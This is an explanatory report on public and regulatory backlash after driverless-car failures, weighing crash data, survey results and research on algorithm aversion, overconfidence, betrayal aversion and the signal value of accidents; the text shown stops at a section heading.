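# Public backlash against failures of autonomous systems, and how trust in automated driving responds to accidents

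## What counts as a backlash, and what it is measured against

A backlash against an autonomous system is a negative reaction to one of its failures, and the best-documented cases involve driverless cars. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, a city in central China, and some passengers sat in them for nearly two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Police reported no injuries. The Chinese authorities nonetheless stopped issuing new permits to any driverless-car company in the country, according to people familiar with the decision cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026).

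The national freeze looks like a large reaction to a traffic jam. Whether it was too large depends on what it is compared with. It will seem absurd to someone who counts injuries, but may seem mild to someone who wonders what else could stop a hundred cars at once. So before asking whether and why people overreact to such failures, it helps to establish what the reaction consists of and how large it should have been.

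Driverless taxis (robotaxis) are growing fast in number but are still few compared with ordinary cars, so most people with an opinion about driverless cars have probably never sat in one. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. It served 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It then had roughly 4,000 cars, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. The largest service in China is Apollo Go, which belongs to the search company Baidu and owned the cars that stopped in Wuhan. It operates in 28 cities worldwide and has driven more than 240 million kilometres without a human driver, according to Baidu's second-quarter results as reported in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*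 (2026). Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide had about 1,700 and 1,000 vehicles in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026).

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Many more people have used software that steers and brakes while they watch the road, and often call that "self-driving" too. The engineering body SAE International separates the two with a six-level scale. The names in the table come from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and the duties and examples come from its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

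| Level | SAE's name | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drive; the car only warns or helps for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drive and supervise; the car steers or controls speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Supervise constantly; the car steers and controls speed | Lane centering with adaptive cruise control |
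| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Take over when the car asks | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Nothing, within set conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Nothing, anywhere | As Level 4, in all conditions |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but from here on this report follows ordinary use and applies the term to Level 2 software such as Tesla's Autopilot. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car because it drives itself only in certain places and conditions.

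Two details of the scheme matter for arguments about fault. First, a level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in a car park. Second, the design determines the human's role, whatever the human actually does. If a driver stops watching the road while the car holds its speed, SAE International still counts that person as the driver, though a negligent one.

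Crash counts are misleading when they mix automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) with Level 2 systems. In the United States, the main public record comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets a lower reporting threshold for automated driving than for Level 2. Property damage above a set amount is enough to make a robotaxi crash reportable, while a Level 2 crash must be reported only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or another unprotected road user.

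A robotaxi operator usually learns of a crash within moments from the car's own data, whereas the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may learn of one only if the owner gets in touch. Comparing crash totals for the two kinds of system therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are, and adding the totals together attributes to driverless cars crashes that a human was supposed to prevent. Some companies have also, in the past, filed one kind of system under the other's heading. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 crashes with automated driving in use between July 2021 and June 2025, but this record can't provide a crash rate on its own because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

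Opinion polls have a similar problem when they don't distinguish between levels of automation. The yearly surveys behind the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* explained the levels to respondents before asking about them, and trust in Level 2 rose over those years while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. A poll that asked only about "self-driving cars" would have combined these opposite trends and might have shown no change. The AAA Foundation's question about taxis concerned Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere at any time, but the robotaxis now on the street are Level 4, so some of the discomfort recorded may be about a vehicle that nobody can hail yet.

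### Four reactions under one name

"Backlash" has at least four meanings in writing on this subject. It can mean a fall in stated trust, which surveys measure as fear, discomfort or unwillingness to ride. It can mean blame, including how much fault people assign after a crash and whether they assign it to the software, the company or a human. It can also mean people refusing rides or vandalising the cars, or officials restricting a service by suspending a permit, closing certain roads to it or refusing to let it grow.

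These often don't rise and fall together. In California in 2026, for example, Waymo halted its freeway rides in May, after its cars had driven into construction zones, and brought them back gradually from the end of July. According to state figures analysed by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, the company provided about 315,000 rides a week in June and about 288,000 a week in July and August. Its September total was 1,528,823, its highest for any month in the state and 50% more than in September 2025. Within weeks of that record, the state barred its cars from freeways altogether.

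In the national surveys, stated trust in Level 4 was still falling in 2025, the year in which Waymo, by its own account as quoted by Hong, more than tripled its volume to 15 million rides. Both can be true because the surveys sample the whole country and the riders live in a handful of cities. Ride counts also depend on more than willingness to ride. Some of the people missing in July may have been willing but unable to get a freeway trip, and Hubbard thinks the dip lines up with the pause.

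Regulators can restrict autonomous vehicles even when nothing has failed. In 2024 residents of Wuhan protested against Apollo Go because they feared for taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators froze approvals for several months to calm them, according to The Star. A freeze alone is therefore weak evidence that an accident has frightened anyone. A freeze also doesn't necessarily halt the industry. Caixin Global reported that Pony.ai added 250 cars in the spring of 2026, although the later freeze was in force for much of that time. The company presumably used permits it already had or added the cars in other countries.

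Six incidents supply most of the cases in which a failure did come first:

- May 2016: a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died.
- March 2018: a test car of the ride-hailing company Uber, with an operator on board to supervise it, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
- October 2023: in San Francisco a driverless car of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, and then dragged her.
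- December 2025: a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled in the streets.
- March 2026: Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan.
- November 2026: California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after further incursions into construction zones, as Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reported.

The Tesla had Level 2 automation, so its driver was responsible for watching the road. Uber's car is harder to classify, because the company was developing software for driverless service but had a person in the seat to catch its mistakes. The remaining four incidents involved cars with nobody at the wheel. The triggers for a reaction also changed over time. Someone died or was seriously injured in each of the three earlier incidents, while the three later ones involved blocked roads and cars in places where they should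 not have been.

### Three yardsticks

Calling a reaction outsized means it is larger than it should be, but people who use the word seldom say how they decided what size it should be. There are three possible standards for comparison.

The most intuitive baseline is the reaction to the same event with a human driver. Experimenters can make this comparison quite cleanly by having two groups read the same account of a crash with only the driver changed, so that any difference in the blame they assign is due to the machine. The comparison is harder with real events. In December 2025 a robotaxi of the company Hellobike struck two people near a pedestrian crossing in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, and one of them was trapped under the car until bystanders and police lifted it. The city suspended the company's local service, which remains suspended, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity*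 page on Baidu. Had a human taxi driver hit the same two people, the police would have investigated that driver, and it is hard to imagine the city taking all the firm's other taxis off the road.

By that standard the suspension was disproportionate. But a company's cars all run the same software, so a fault in one could affect the others in a way that one bad driver's faults would not affect the company's other drivers. The comparison barely works for Wuhan, because a hundred human taxi drivers would not all suddenly stop in the same minute.

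A different standard is measured risk, which compares crashes or injuries per mile with the figure for human drivers. By this standard, a reaction is too strong if people fear or forbid a car that hurts fewer people than the drivers it would replace. Rates also correct for growth, which news coverage of single incidents cannot do. Hubbard gives 201 collisions for Waymo in California in the third quarter of 2026, over 33.3 million miles, or 6.0 per million. If Waymo had five times as many cars on the same roads, each driving as much and as safely, Californians would hear of about a thousand collisions a quarter, but the risk of a single trip would be the same. A fair human figure for comparison is hard to find, because the California count includes any contact, however minor, and human drivers do not report every scraped bumper to the state.

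Averages also don't show how failures are spread over time. If each of 1,000 cars breaks down on one day in a thousand, independently of the rest, about one car blocks a road on a typical day. If a shared fault instead stops all 1,000 together once every thousand days, the average is still one stopped car a day, but the fleet is less safe because so many cars stopped at once could block fire engines.

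The remaining yardstick is what the event reveals about future risk, apart from the harm it did. Psychologists of risk call this an accident's signal value. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the likelier cause in Wuhan was a communication breakdown between the cars and the company's central system, and that the driving software was probably not at fault. If that is right, the same thing could happen in any city that depends on a similar link, perhaps during a fire or a flood, so pausing new permits while officials check for the weakness looks fairly sensible. Officials did check, and *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026) reports that permits resumed in some cities after an industry-wide review ended in late June.

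Waymo's trouble at construction zones is similar. According to Popa, its software recall after the incidents in May covered 3,871 vehicles, which must have been most or all of its fleet, whereas a human driver's mistake at roadworks is evidence about only that driver.

Signal value is also the easiest of the three standards to abuse. Almost any restriction can seem prudent if its defenders can call the failure a warning without saying how much they learned from it. Outsiders could hardly judge how much the Wuhan failure revealed, because Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong when FintecDaily reported the service's partial return in September.

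Whether a response seems proportionate can depend on the standard used to judge it. In Zhuzhou, a car ran into two people, and one company lost its service in one city. In Wuhan, a hundred cars from a famous company were stranded and nobody was hurt, but China stopped issuing permits nationwide. The less harmful failure drew the larger response. That may still be proportionate if the Wuhan failure suggested more about other cars in other cities, though it may also just have attracted more attention.

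The three main explanations of the backlash each measure it against a different standard. Those who consider it an error of judgement chiefly compare the machine with a human driver, and argue that people condemn in a machine what they would forgive in a person. Those who consider it reasonable judge it by what a failure reveals. Those who argue that news media, officials and organised groups enlarge the backlash usually start from measured risk and ask who or what caused the excess. The three camps can therefore argue for a long time without addressing each other's points. Proof that robotaxis injure fewer people per mile does not answer someone who is worried about a fault that every car shares. Nor does that worry explain why one informative failure stays in the news for weeks while another passes almost unnoticed.

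## The view that the backlash is an error of judgement

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation before crossing. The requests arrived faster than the team could answer them, so some cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. Local news covered the stalled cars and a city supervisor called for a hearing, although nobody was hurt. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) points out that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and those deaths got no such attention.

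Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, regards this as a double standard. Slotkin argues that people want machines to work flawlessly but accept deaths caused by human drivers as a normal part of travel, and so hold back cars that would kill fewer people. Defant (2026) makes the same complaint in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, calling human driving a "mass-casualty system we have normalized".

Comparing one evening's news with one day's deaths is loose, because the deaths come from all driving in the United States, while the stalled cars belonged to one company in one city. The figure of 115 deaths a day is also a little high for 2025. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, cite a federal estimate of 36,640 deaths that year, or about 100 a day. The argument needs a rate per mile, though Waymo's published rates do favour its cars.

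People are probably not complacent about human drivers either. In a 2024 Pew survey that Rafe and Das analysed, 49% of Americans thought people in their community were driving less safely than five years earlier, and 78% called drivers distracted by phones a major local problem. Respondents who worried more about local driving rated AI's driving slightly higher relative to humans', but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two tendencies almost cancelled out. Many people seem to be alarmed by human drivers without wanting a machine to replace them.

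Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) argue in *How safe is safe enough?* that algorithm aversion and the better-than-average effect lead people to demand more safety than driverless cars may be able to offer. They also argue that betrayal aversion, a special resentment of harm from things that should protect us, makes each accident count for more. They advise policy-makers to understand these psychological biases without sharing them.

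People can prefer human drivers without being mistaken. Someone may enjoy a taxi driver's company, or the feeling of holding the wheel, and accept some extra risk in return. To show that the preference is an error, one has to show that people misread the evidence or misjudge themselves.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) proposes that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. The paper introduces this hypothesis with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid a jam and arrives twenty minutes late. The driver will probably dismiss the mistake, but might hesitate to use a satnav again if it had suggested the same detour.

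In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They received real data on past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Before the round that counted, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of $1 for each of ten forecasts that landed within 5 percentiles of the actual result.

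Choosing the model was worth $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the human forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen both sets of forecasts, although 610 of these 741 people (83%) across the five studies saw the model do better. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

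The result held when the task changed to ranking US states by airline passengers, where human forecasts contained 90–97% more error than the model's. It also held when people chose between the model and a stranger, so hurt pride can't be the whole explanation. The evidence was weaker in the first airline study, where the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts. Similar studies before it had given weaker results, so Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the study with 1,036 people and found a clear effect.

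Why people make this error is less obvious. Participants in every group believed the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right, which counts against the explanation that people want a perfect forecast and think only a human can make one. In the large airline study, the researchers measured this belief by asking participants how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly.

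| Forecaster | Expected with no practice | Expected after watching that forecaster | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

People began with absurdly high expectations of both the human and the model, so most of their disappointment was a sensible correction. By this measure, they also lowered their expectations of both by the same proportion, about half. Their error was in the choice that followed. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. That is a real bias, since it cost them money, but an eight-point gap is too small to show a general refusal to trust machines.

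Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. That belief was reasonable for a fixed formula, but it fits driverless cars poorly because their developers revise the software after a failure.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This looks like the reverse of the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe, but the two findings are compatible because participants in the 2019 experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Similarly, in the first admissions study, people with no practice had more confidence in the model (3.04 on a five-point scale) than in themselves (2.70), and the model's lead disappeared only among those who had watched it perform. The aversion therefore seems to come from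 experience of error. That makes it a plausible explanation for a backlash after an accident, but a weaker one for distrust among people who have never followed the subject.

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note a "softer" form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human to an algorithm in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Much of the aversion to driverless cars that surveys record is probably of this kind. Someone who has never seen a comparison of crash rates may be badly informed, but has not ignored the evidence as Dietvorst's participants did.

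Later experiments suggest that the bias depends on which method people consider normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 people. Participants judged an algorithm's error more harshly than an identical human error when the decision was described as one humans normally made, but the difference shrank when it was described as one algorithms normally made. If this carries over to roads, some of the harshness towards driverless cars should fade as the cars become ordinary.

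Information can also help. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2024), showing people how accurate the two kinds of forecast were could eliminate the effect of feedback on their preferences. But people may give a machine less credit than a person for the same good record. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical runs of successes and failures and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human. This may partly explain why, as Slotkin complains, strong safety data have not brought more public trust.

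Two large reviews give a sense of how big the bias is. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect. The statistical output behind the paper, *Descriptive Statistics*, contains several figures that bear on driverless cars:

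| Type of comparison | Average effect | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms the human | −0.11 (not significant) | 35 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 | 351 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 (not significant) | 86 |
| AI against a non-expert human | 0.01 (not significant) | 83 |
| AI in transportation | −0.80 | 7 |
| Studies from 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 300 |

The top row comes closest to the strict meaning of algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm that performs better, and its average effect is indistinguishable from zero. The transportation figure is large, but it rests on seven results and has a wide margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that people are unusually reluctant to accept algorithms in vehicles. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, supports the contrast between extensive and limited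 autonomy. It found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. A robotaxi passenger has no such control over the driving.

The other review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) by Xin Qin and colleagues, covers 163 studies and tries to reconcile the conflicting findings. As MIT's *How we really judge AI* explains, people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task needs no personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer a human, by about half a standard deviation on average. A taxi ride needs little personal treatment, so on this account attitudes to driverless cars should depend mainly on whether people believe the cars drive better than humans, and many sceptics may not believe it. The reviews disagree about AI with a physical form, which matters here because a driverless car has one. Zehnle and colleagues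 found robots the least welcome form of AI, whereas Qin and colleagues found them more welcome than algorithms without a physical form.

### The better-than-average effect

Slotkin explains the double standard by saying that nearly every driver feels above average, so people compare a new machine with an idealised version of themselves. A person who believes they drive much more safely than most will see nothing to gain from a car that is slightly safer than most drivers.

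Many people believe they drive more safely than average. Shariff and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer among 1,745 people was 66%. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) also found that most drivers rate themselves above average and concluded that a car "safer than a human driver" may not be safe enough to satisfy them.

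An obvious objection is that most drivers can in fact be safer than average. If ten drivers each cover a million miles, and nine have one crash while the tenth has eleven, the total is 20 crashes and the average is two. Nine of the ten are then safer than average, and each of them could truthfully tell Shariff and colleagues that accidents would fall by half if everyone drove as they did. A driverless car 40% safer than the average would have 1.2 crashes per million miles, so any of the nine who switched to it would be in more danger.

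Real crash risk is skewed in the same direction, though less neatly. The driving-data company Zendrive scored drivers on two weeks of their behaviour and then counted their later collisions. According to the consultancy Milliman, the worst-scoring tenth collided at 3.64 times the average rate and the best tenth at 0.26 times. If all groups drive equally far, the worst tenth accounts for 36% of collisions, and everyone else as a group collides at about 0.71 times the average rate. A car only 10% safer than average would collide more often than this large majority does as a group, so reluctance to ride in one does not prove a bias.

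The objection also changes the case for early deployment. If all ten drivers in the example switch to the car that is 40% safer than average, crashes fall from 20 to 12, but if only the tenth driver switches, they fall to 10.2. Most of the benefit comes from replacing the worst drivers, and nothing guarantees that they will switch first. Shariff and colleagues observe that people who admit to driving worse than average set lower safety thresholds, but add that people do not judge their own driving very accurately.

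But skewed risk does not justify every driver's high self-rating. In their second survey, Shariff and colleagues asked 896 people what percentage of US drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, so half the sample claimed to be safer than at least 76% of drivers. No more than 24% of drivers can rank that high, however crashes are distributed. If the sample resembles the country's drivers, at least a quarter of respondents must have rated themselves too highly.

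Overconfidence is real, but it's less clear that it makes people demand so much of driverless cars. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from the car. Rafe and Das also cite 2024 work by Agarwal and De Freitas, which found that consumers want less automation for themselves than for other people, and traced the difference to flattering views of their own driving rather than different views of the technology. That fits Slotkin's account well.

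An experiment by Shariff and colleagues does not fit this view well. In May 2018 they recruited 1,925 people online and told half of them about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one of the examples. On average, that half rated their own driving safety at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They were also less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands on driverless cars did not detectably change.

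If people set their standard for driverless cars by how well they think they drive, lowering their opinion of their own driving should have lowered that standard. The earlier correlation may have another cause, such as some respondents' habit of giving high ratings on every scale. Shariff and colleagues concede that self-image may not have a tight causal effect on what people ask of driverless cars. Slotkin relies heavily on this mechanism, although it has the weakest causal evidence.

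### Betrayal aversion

People react with special hostility when something meant to protect them harms them. The main evidence comes from experiments that Koehler and Gershoff published in 2003, which Shariff and colleagues summarise. In one, people awarded higher punitive damages to the victims of a fire when a smoke alarm had caused it than when a refrigerator had, even though the fire was no worse.

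Another experiment offered participants a choice of two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, for a total risk of 1.01%. Participants chose the first, nearly doubling their risk to avoid the 0.01% chance that the vaccine itself would hurt them.

Shariff and colleagues think the same thing happens with driverless cars, because companies and officials have advertised them as a way to save lives. A common promise was that the cars would prevent up to 94% of road deaths. That figure is the share of fatal crashes in which human error was the immediate cause, so the promise assumed that none of these crashes would happen without human drivers and that automation would cause no new kinds of crash. Every death then looks like a broken promise. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the industry should talk less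 about safety and more about convenience, such as being able to do something else during a tiresome commute.

This is an extrapolation, since the experiments were about alarms and vaccines, which are meant to protect people, while a car is mainly a means of transport. An experiment could test it by describing the same crash to two groups and telling only one that the manufacturer had promised safer roads. If betrayal matters, the group told about the promise should be angrier.

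It's also debatable whether betrayal aversion is an error. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that such moral rules of thumb can misfire. Koehler and Gershoff, who documented the effect, accepted that people use these rules but replied in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005) that avoiding betrayal by a safety product may be reasonable. The vaccine choice still looks hard to defend for someone who cares only about staying healthy. The punitive damages are easier to defend, because they are partly meant to deter, and a society may have good reason to deter makers of faulty smoke alarms more strongly than makers of faulty refrigerators.

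### How safe people say the cars must be

The demand for near-perfection is the most quoted evidence for this view, and what it shows depends largely on how researchers asked about it. In their first survey, Shariff and colleagues told half the respondents to imagine that Uber and Lyft had begun offering self-driving cars, and the other half to imagine that the companies had begun calculating the safety of each human driver. Everyone then set a slider to the minimum safety they would require before accepting a ride, from 0% (the accident rate of the average human driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

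Because the questions differed only in who was driving, they also give a fairly direct measure of aversion to the machine. At the 75% and 90% safety levels, fewer people would ride with the machine than with an equally safe human. At 50% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 10% more people would ride with the machine. Shariff and colleagues suspect that some enthusiasts would ride in a driverless car however badly it drove. In the second survey, 19 people would have accepted a driverless car that ranked at the very bottom for safety, while only one would have accepted a human driver that bad. In the 2018 experiment, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79%.

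In a 2020 experiment that Rafe and Das describe, Liu and colleagues similarly found that matching human drivers' safety record was far from enough for public acceptance. People wanted the automated system to be substantially safer.

The gap between 68 and 79 is suggestive, but it need not reflect an error of judgement. Respondents may have doubted that anyone could know a new machine's safety as well as a taxi driver's. They may also have wanted things from a human driver that are unrelated to crashes, a possibility Shariff and colleagues raise.

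The exact thresholds are less reliable than the gap. In the second survey, the question was how much safer a self-driving car would have to be before the respondent would buy one, but the slider beneath it was about riding in one. In the worked examples, a car that was "50% safer" halved the lifetime risk of dying in a crash. But the slider was for the percentage of drivers the car should be safer than, so 50% meant a car no safer than the median driver. Someone who wanted the risk halved and set the slider to 50 would have chosen a much lower safety standard than they intended.

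Timing may also have affected the results, since the 2018 experiment took place two months after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. People set a number for a future car, with no price, waiting time or rain to consider. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was hypothetical, and they mention anecdotes of passengers who are nervous at first but soon become comfortable, even too trusting. Many people rode with Waymo in California during its record month there, September 2026, but we can't infer from this how many of the rest would refuse.

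Research on AI in general only partly supports the idea that aversion shrinks when choices are real. Zehnle and colleagues report smaller effects in more realistic studies. The average effect was −0.14 where researchers measured behaviour and −0.23 where they did not. It was −0.16 where participants had money at stake and −0.22 where they had none. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the few field studies showed no less aversion than the rest.

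Stated trust in Level 4 cars was still falling in 2025, although a car with Waymo's claimed record would very probably be safer than 79% of drivers, the level that the average respondent asked for in 2018. Waymo, in figures that Slotkin quotes, reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same roads. On Zendrive's figures, a car as safe as the best tenth of drivers would have about 74% fewer collisions than average, though the two numbers count different kinds of crash. If the respondents' answers described a real condition for acceptance, trust should have risen as the record improved. Either most people have not heard or do not believe the figures, or respondents were using the 0-to-100 scale to express unease rather than to set a threshold.

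## The view that the backlash is a reasonable response

People who feel uneasy about a car with a good crash record may be responding to something the record leaves out. Psychologists have long argued this about other technologies. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic warned that well-intended safety policies may not work if policymakers don't understand how people think about risk. The research behind that warning, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, suggested that experts and laypeople often mean different things by "risk". Experts' judgements of how risky an activity is closely follow the number of people it kills each year. Laypeople give roughly similar death counts when asked, but their judgements of risk also depend on other qualities of the hazard.

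Most of those qualities fall under two headings. The first is dread, a gut fear that tends to go with severe consequences and the potential to kill many people at once. The second is how poorly understood the hazard seems. Nuclear reactors scored high on both, and ordinary cars scored low. Slovic and colleagues did not ask about driverless cars, which would presumably have seemed much less familiar than ordinary ones.

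They used the idea that an accident can act as a signal to explain what followed the 1979 reactor failure at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The accident caused no immediate deaths, and they expected few if any later ones, but it led to stricter regulation and higher building costs for the whole industry. In their view, people took it as "an informative and ominous signal" that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it.

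In a test of the idea, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. Their ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. But the number of deaths was unrelated to how much they would worry, how many people they thought should hear about the accident, or how much effort should go into preventing another. These three ratings rose with how much the accident revealed. A bus that skids on ice reveals little, because everyone knows that buses skid on ice. A crash caused by a badly designed steering system in a new model reveals something about every car of that model.

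In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards by how strongly an accident with one or two deaths would warn of similar or worse ones. The average ratings correlated with dread (0.58), with unfamiliarity (0.71), and most strongly with the two combined (0.92).

Both samples were small, and the students' signal ratings correlated so closely with their ratings of overall seriousness (0.94) that they may hardly have separated the two. The studies support the claim that people react to what an accident seems to reveal, but they don't show whether a robotaxi's failure really does reveal much, which depends on how the cars work.

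### One driver in every car

A fleet of driverless cars is more like the model with the bad steering system than the bus on ice. Slap My Bot's blog post *Crashing at scale* describes how two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within a couple of minutes because their software misjudged its unusual appearance. A second human driver would probably have avoided the truck, but the second Waymo made the same mistake as the first because it had the same software.

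An invented example shows how much one failure should worry a reasonable person. Suppose a sound fleet has one serious failure per 100 million miles, a flawed fleet has one per 10 million, and a new fleet has a 5% chance of being flawed. The fleet then has one failure in its first 10 million miles. If failures occur at random, a flawed fleet has a 37% chance of exactly one failure over that distance and a sound fleet has a 9% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these figures:

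chance of a flaw = (0.05 × 0.37) ÷ (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95 × 0.09) ≈ 0.18

The fleet is still probably sound, but the chance of a flaw has risen from 5% to about 18%. The expected failure rate has gone from 1.45 to about 2.6 per 100 million miles, and this applies to every car in the fleet. Further failures over the same distance would quickly settle the matter:

| Failures in the first 10 million miles | Chance that the fleet is flawed |
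|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 96% |

Now suppose that one human driver in twenty is flawed to the same degree, and that a driver has such a failure during a year of ordinary driving. The chance that this driver is flawed rises from 5% to about 34%. This is higher than the chance for the fleet, because the fleet has also driven millions of miles without a failure. But the chance that the driver's neighbour is flawed stays at 5%.

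The size of the jump depends on the invented numbers. If a flawed fleet failed only twice as often as a sound one, a single failure would raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 9.5%. One event is therefore strong evidence of a flaw only if a sound fleet would almost never produce it. Someone who hears that a robotaxi was hit from behind at a red light learns very little about whether its fleet is flawed, since this happens to sound and flawed fleets alike.

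The suspicion should fade if the failure doesn't recur. In the example, the chance of a flaw would fall back to 5% after about 16 million more miles without another such failure, which would take about six weeks at Waymo's pace in California in the third quarter of 2026. There are reasons to count those miles cautiously. Yoshida and Koopman point out in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that a major software change tends to make earlier miles less relevant. Koopman also expects, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, that each tenfold growth in a fleet will bring a new set of problems. Even so, it would be unreasonable to still hold a single failure against a fleet after hundreds of millions of miles without another.

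It's hard to call the public irrational for generalising from one driverless car to all of a company's cars, because Waymo does the same. On 20 April 2026 one of its cars, with nobody inside, detected deep water on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. Four days later the company's safety board decided on a recall. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), put the number of cars involved at 3,791 and the share with the defect at 100%.

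The filing only covers floods, though. A fault in how the software handles standing water is weak evidence of how it handles red lights, so someone who concludes from the flood failures that the cars are dangerous in general needs a further premise. Yoshida and Koopman offer one. They argue that most embarrassing incidents happen because the car did not detect that it was in a situation it had no training for, or because the people supporting it remotely could not get it out. If they are right, a failure in a flood is also evidence about how the car will handle school buses and roadworks, because the same weakness could appear in any unusual situation.

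Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is probably the best-known critic of the industry's reliance on crash rates. "One bad day cancels a lot of good days," he wrote in slides for San Francisco's transportation authority (Koopman, 2023). A reader of his newsletter asked whether it was worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they cause far fewer deaths overall. Koopman replied that it will be years before anyone knows the overall effect, and until then people will compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time. He accepted that this was not "optimal on a purely utilitarian basis" but said society would demand it anyway.

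This argument only predicts how people will behave, so someone who thinks the backlash is an error could agree with all of it. The argument from shared software is a better defence because it explains why one incident should change people's minds. It also implies that a long enough record of safe driving should outweigh the incidents.

### People who never agreed to the risk

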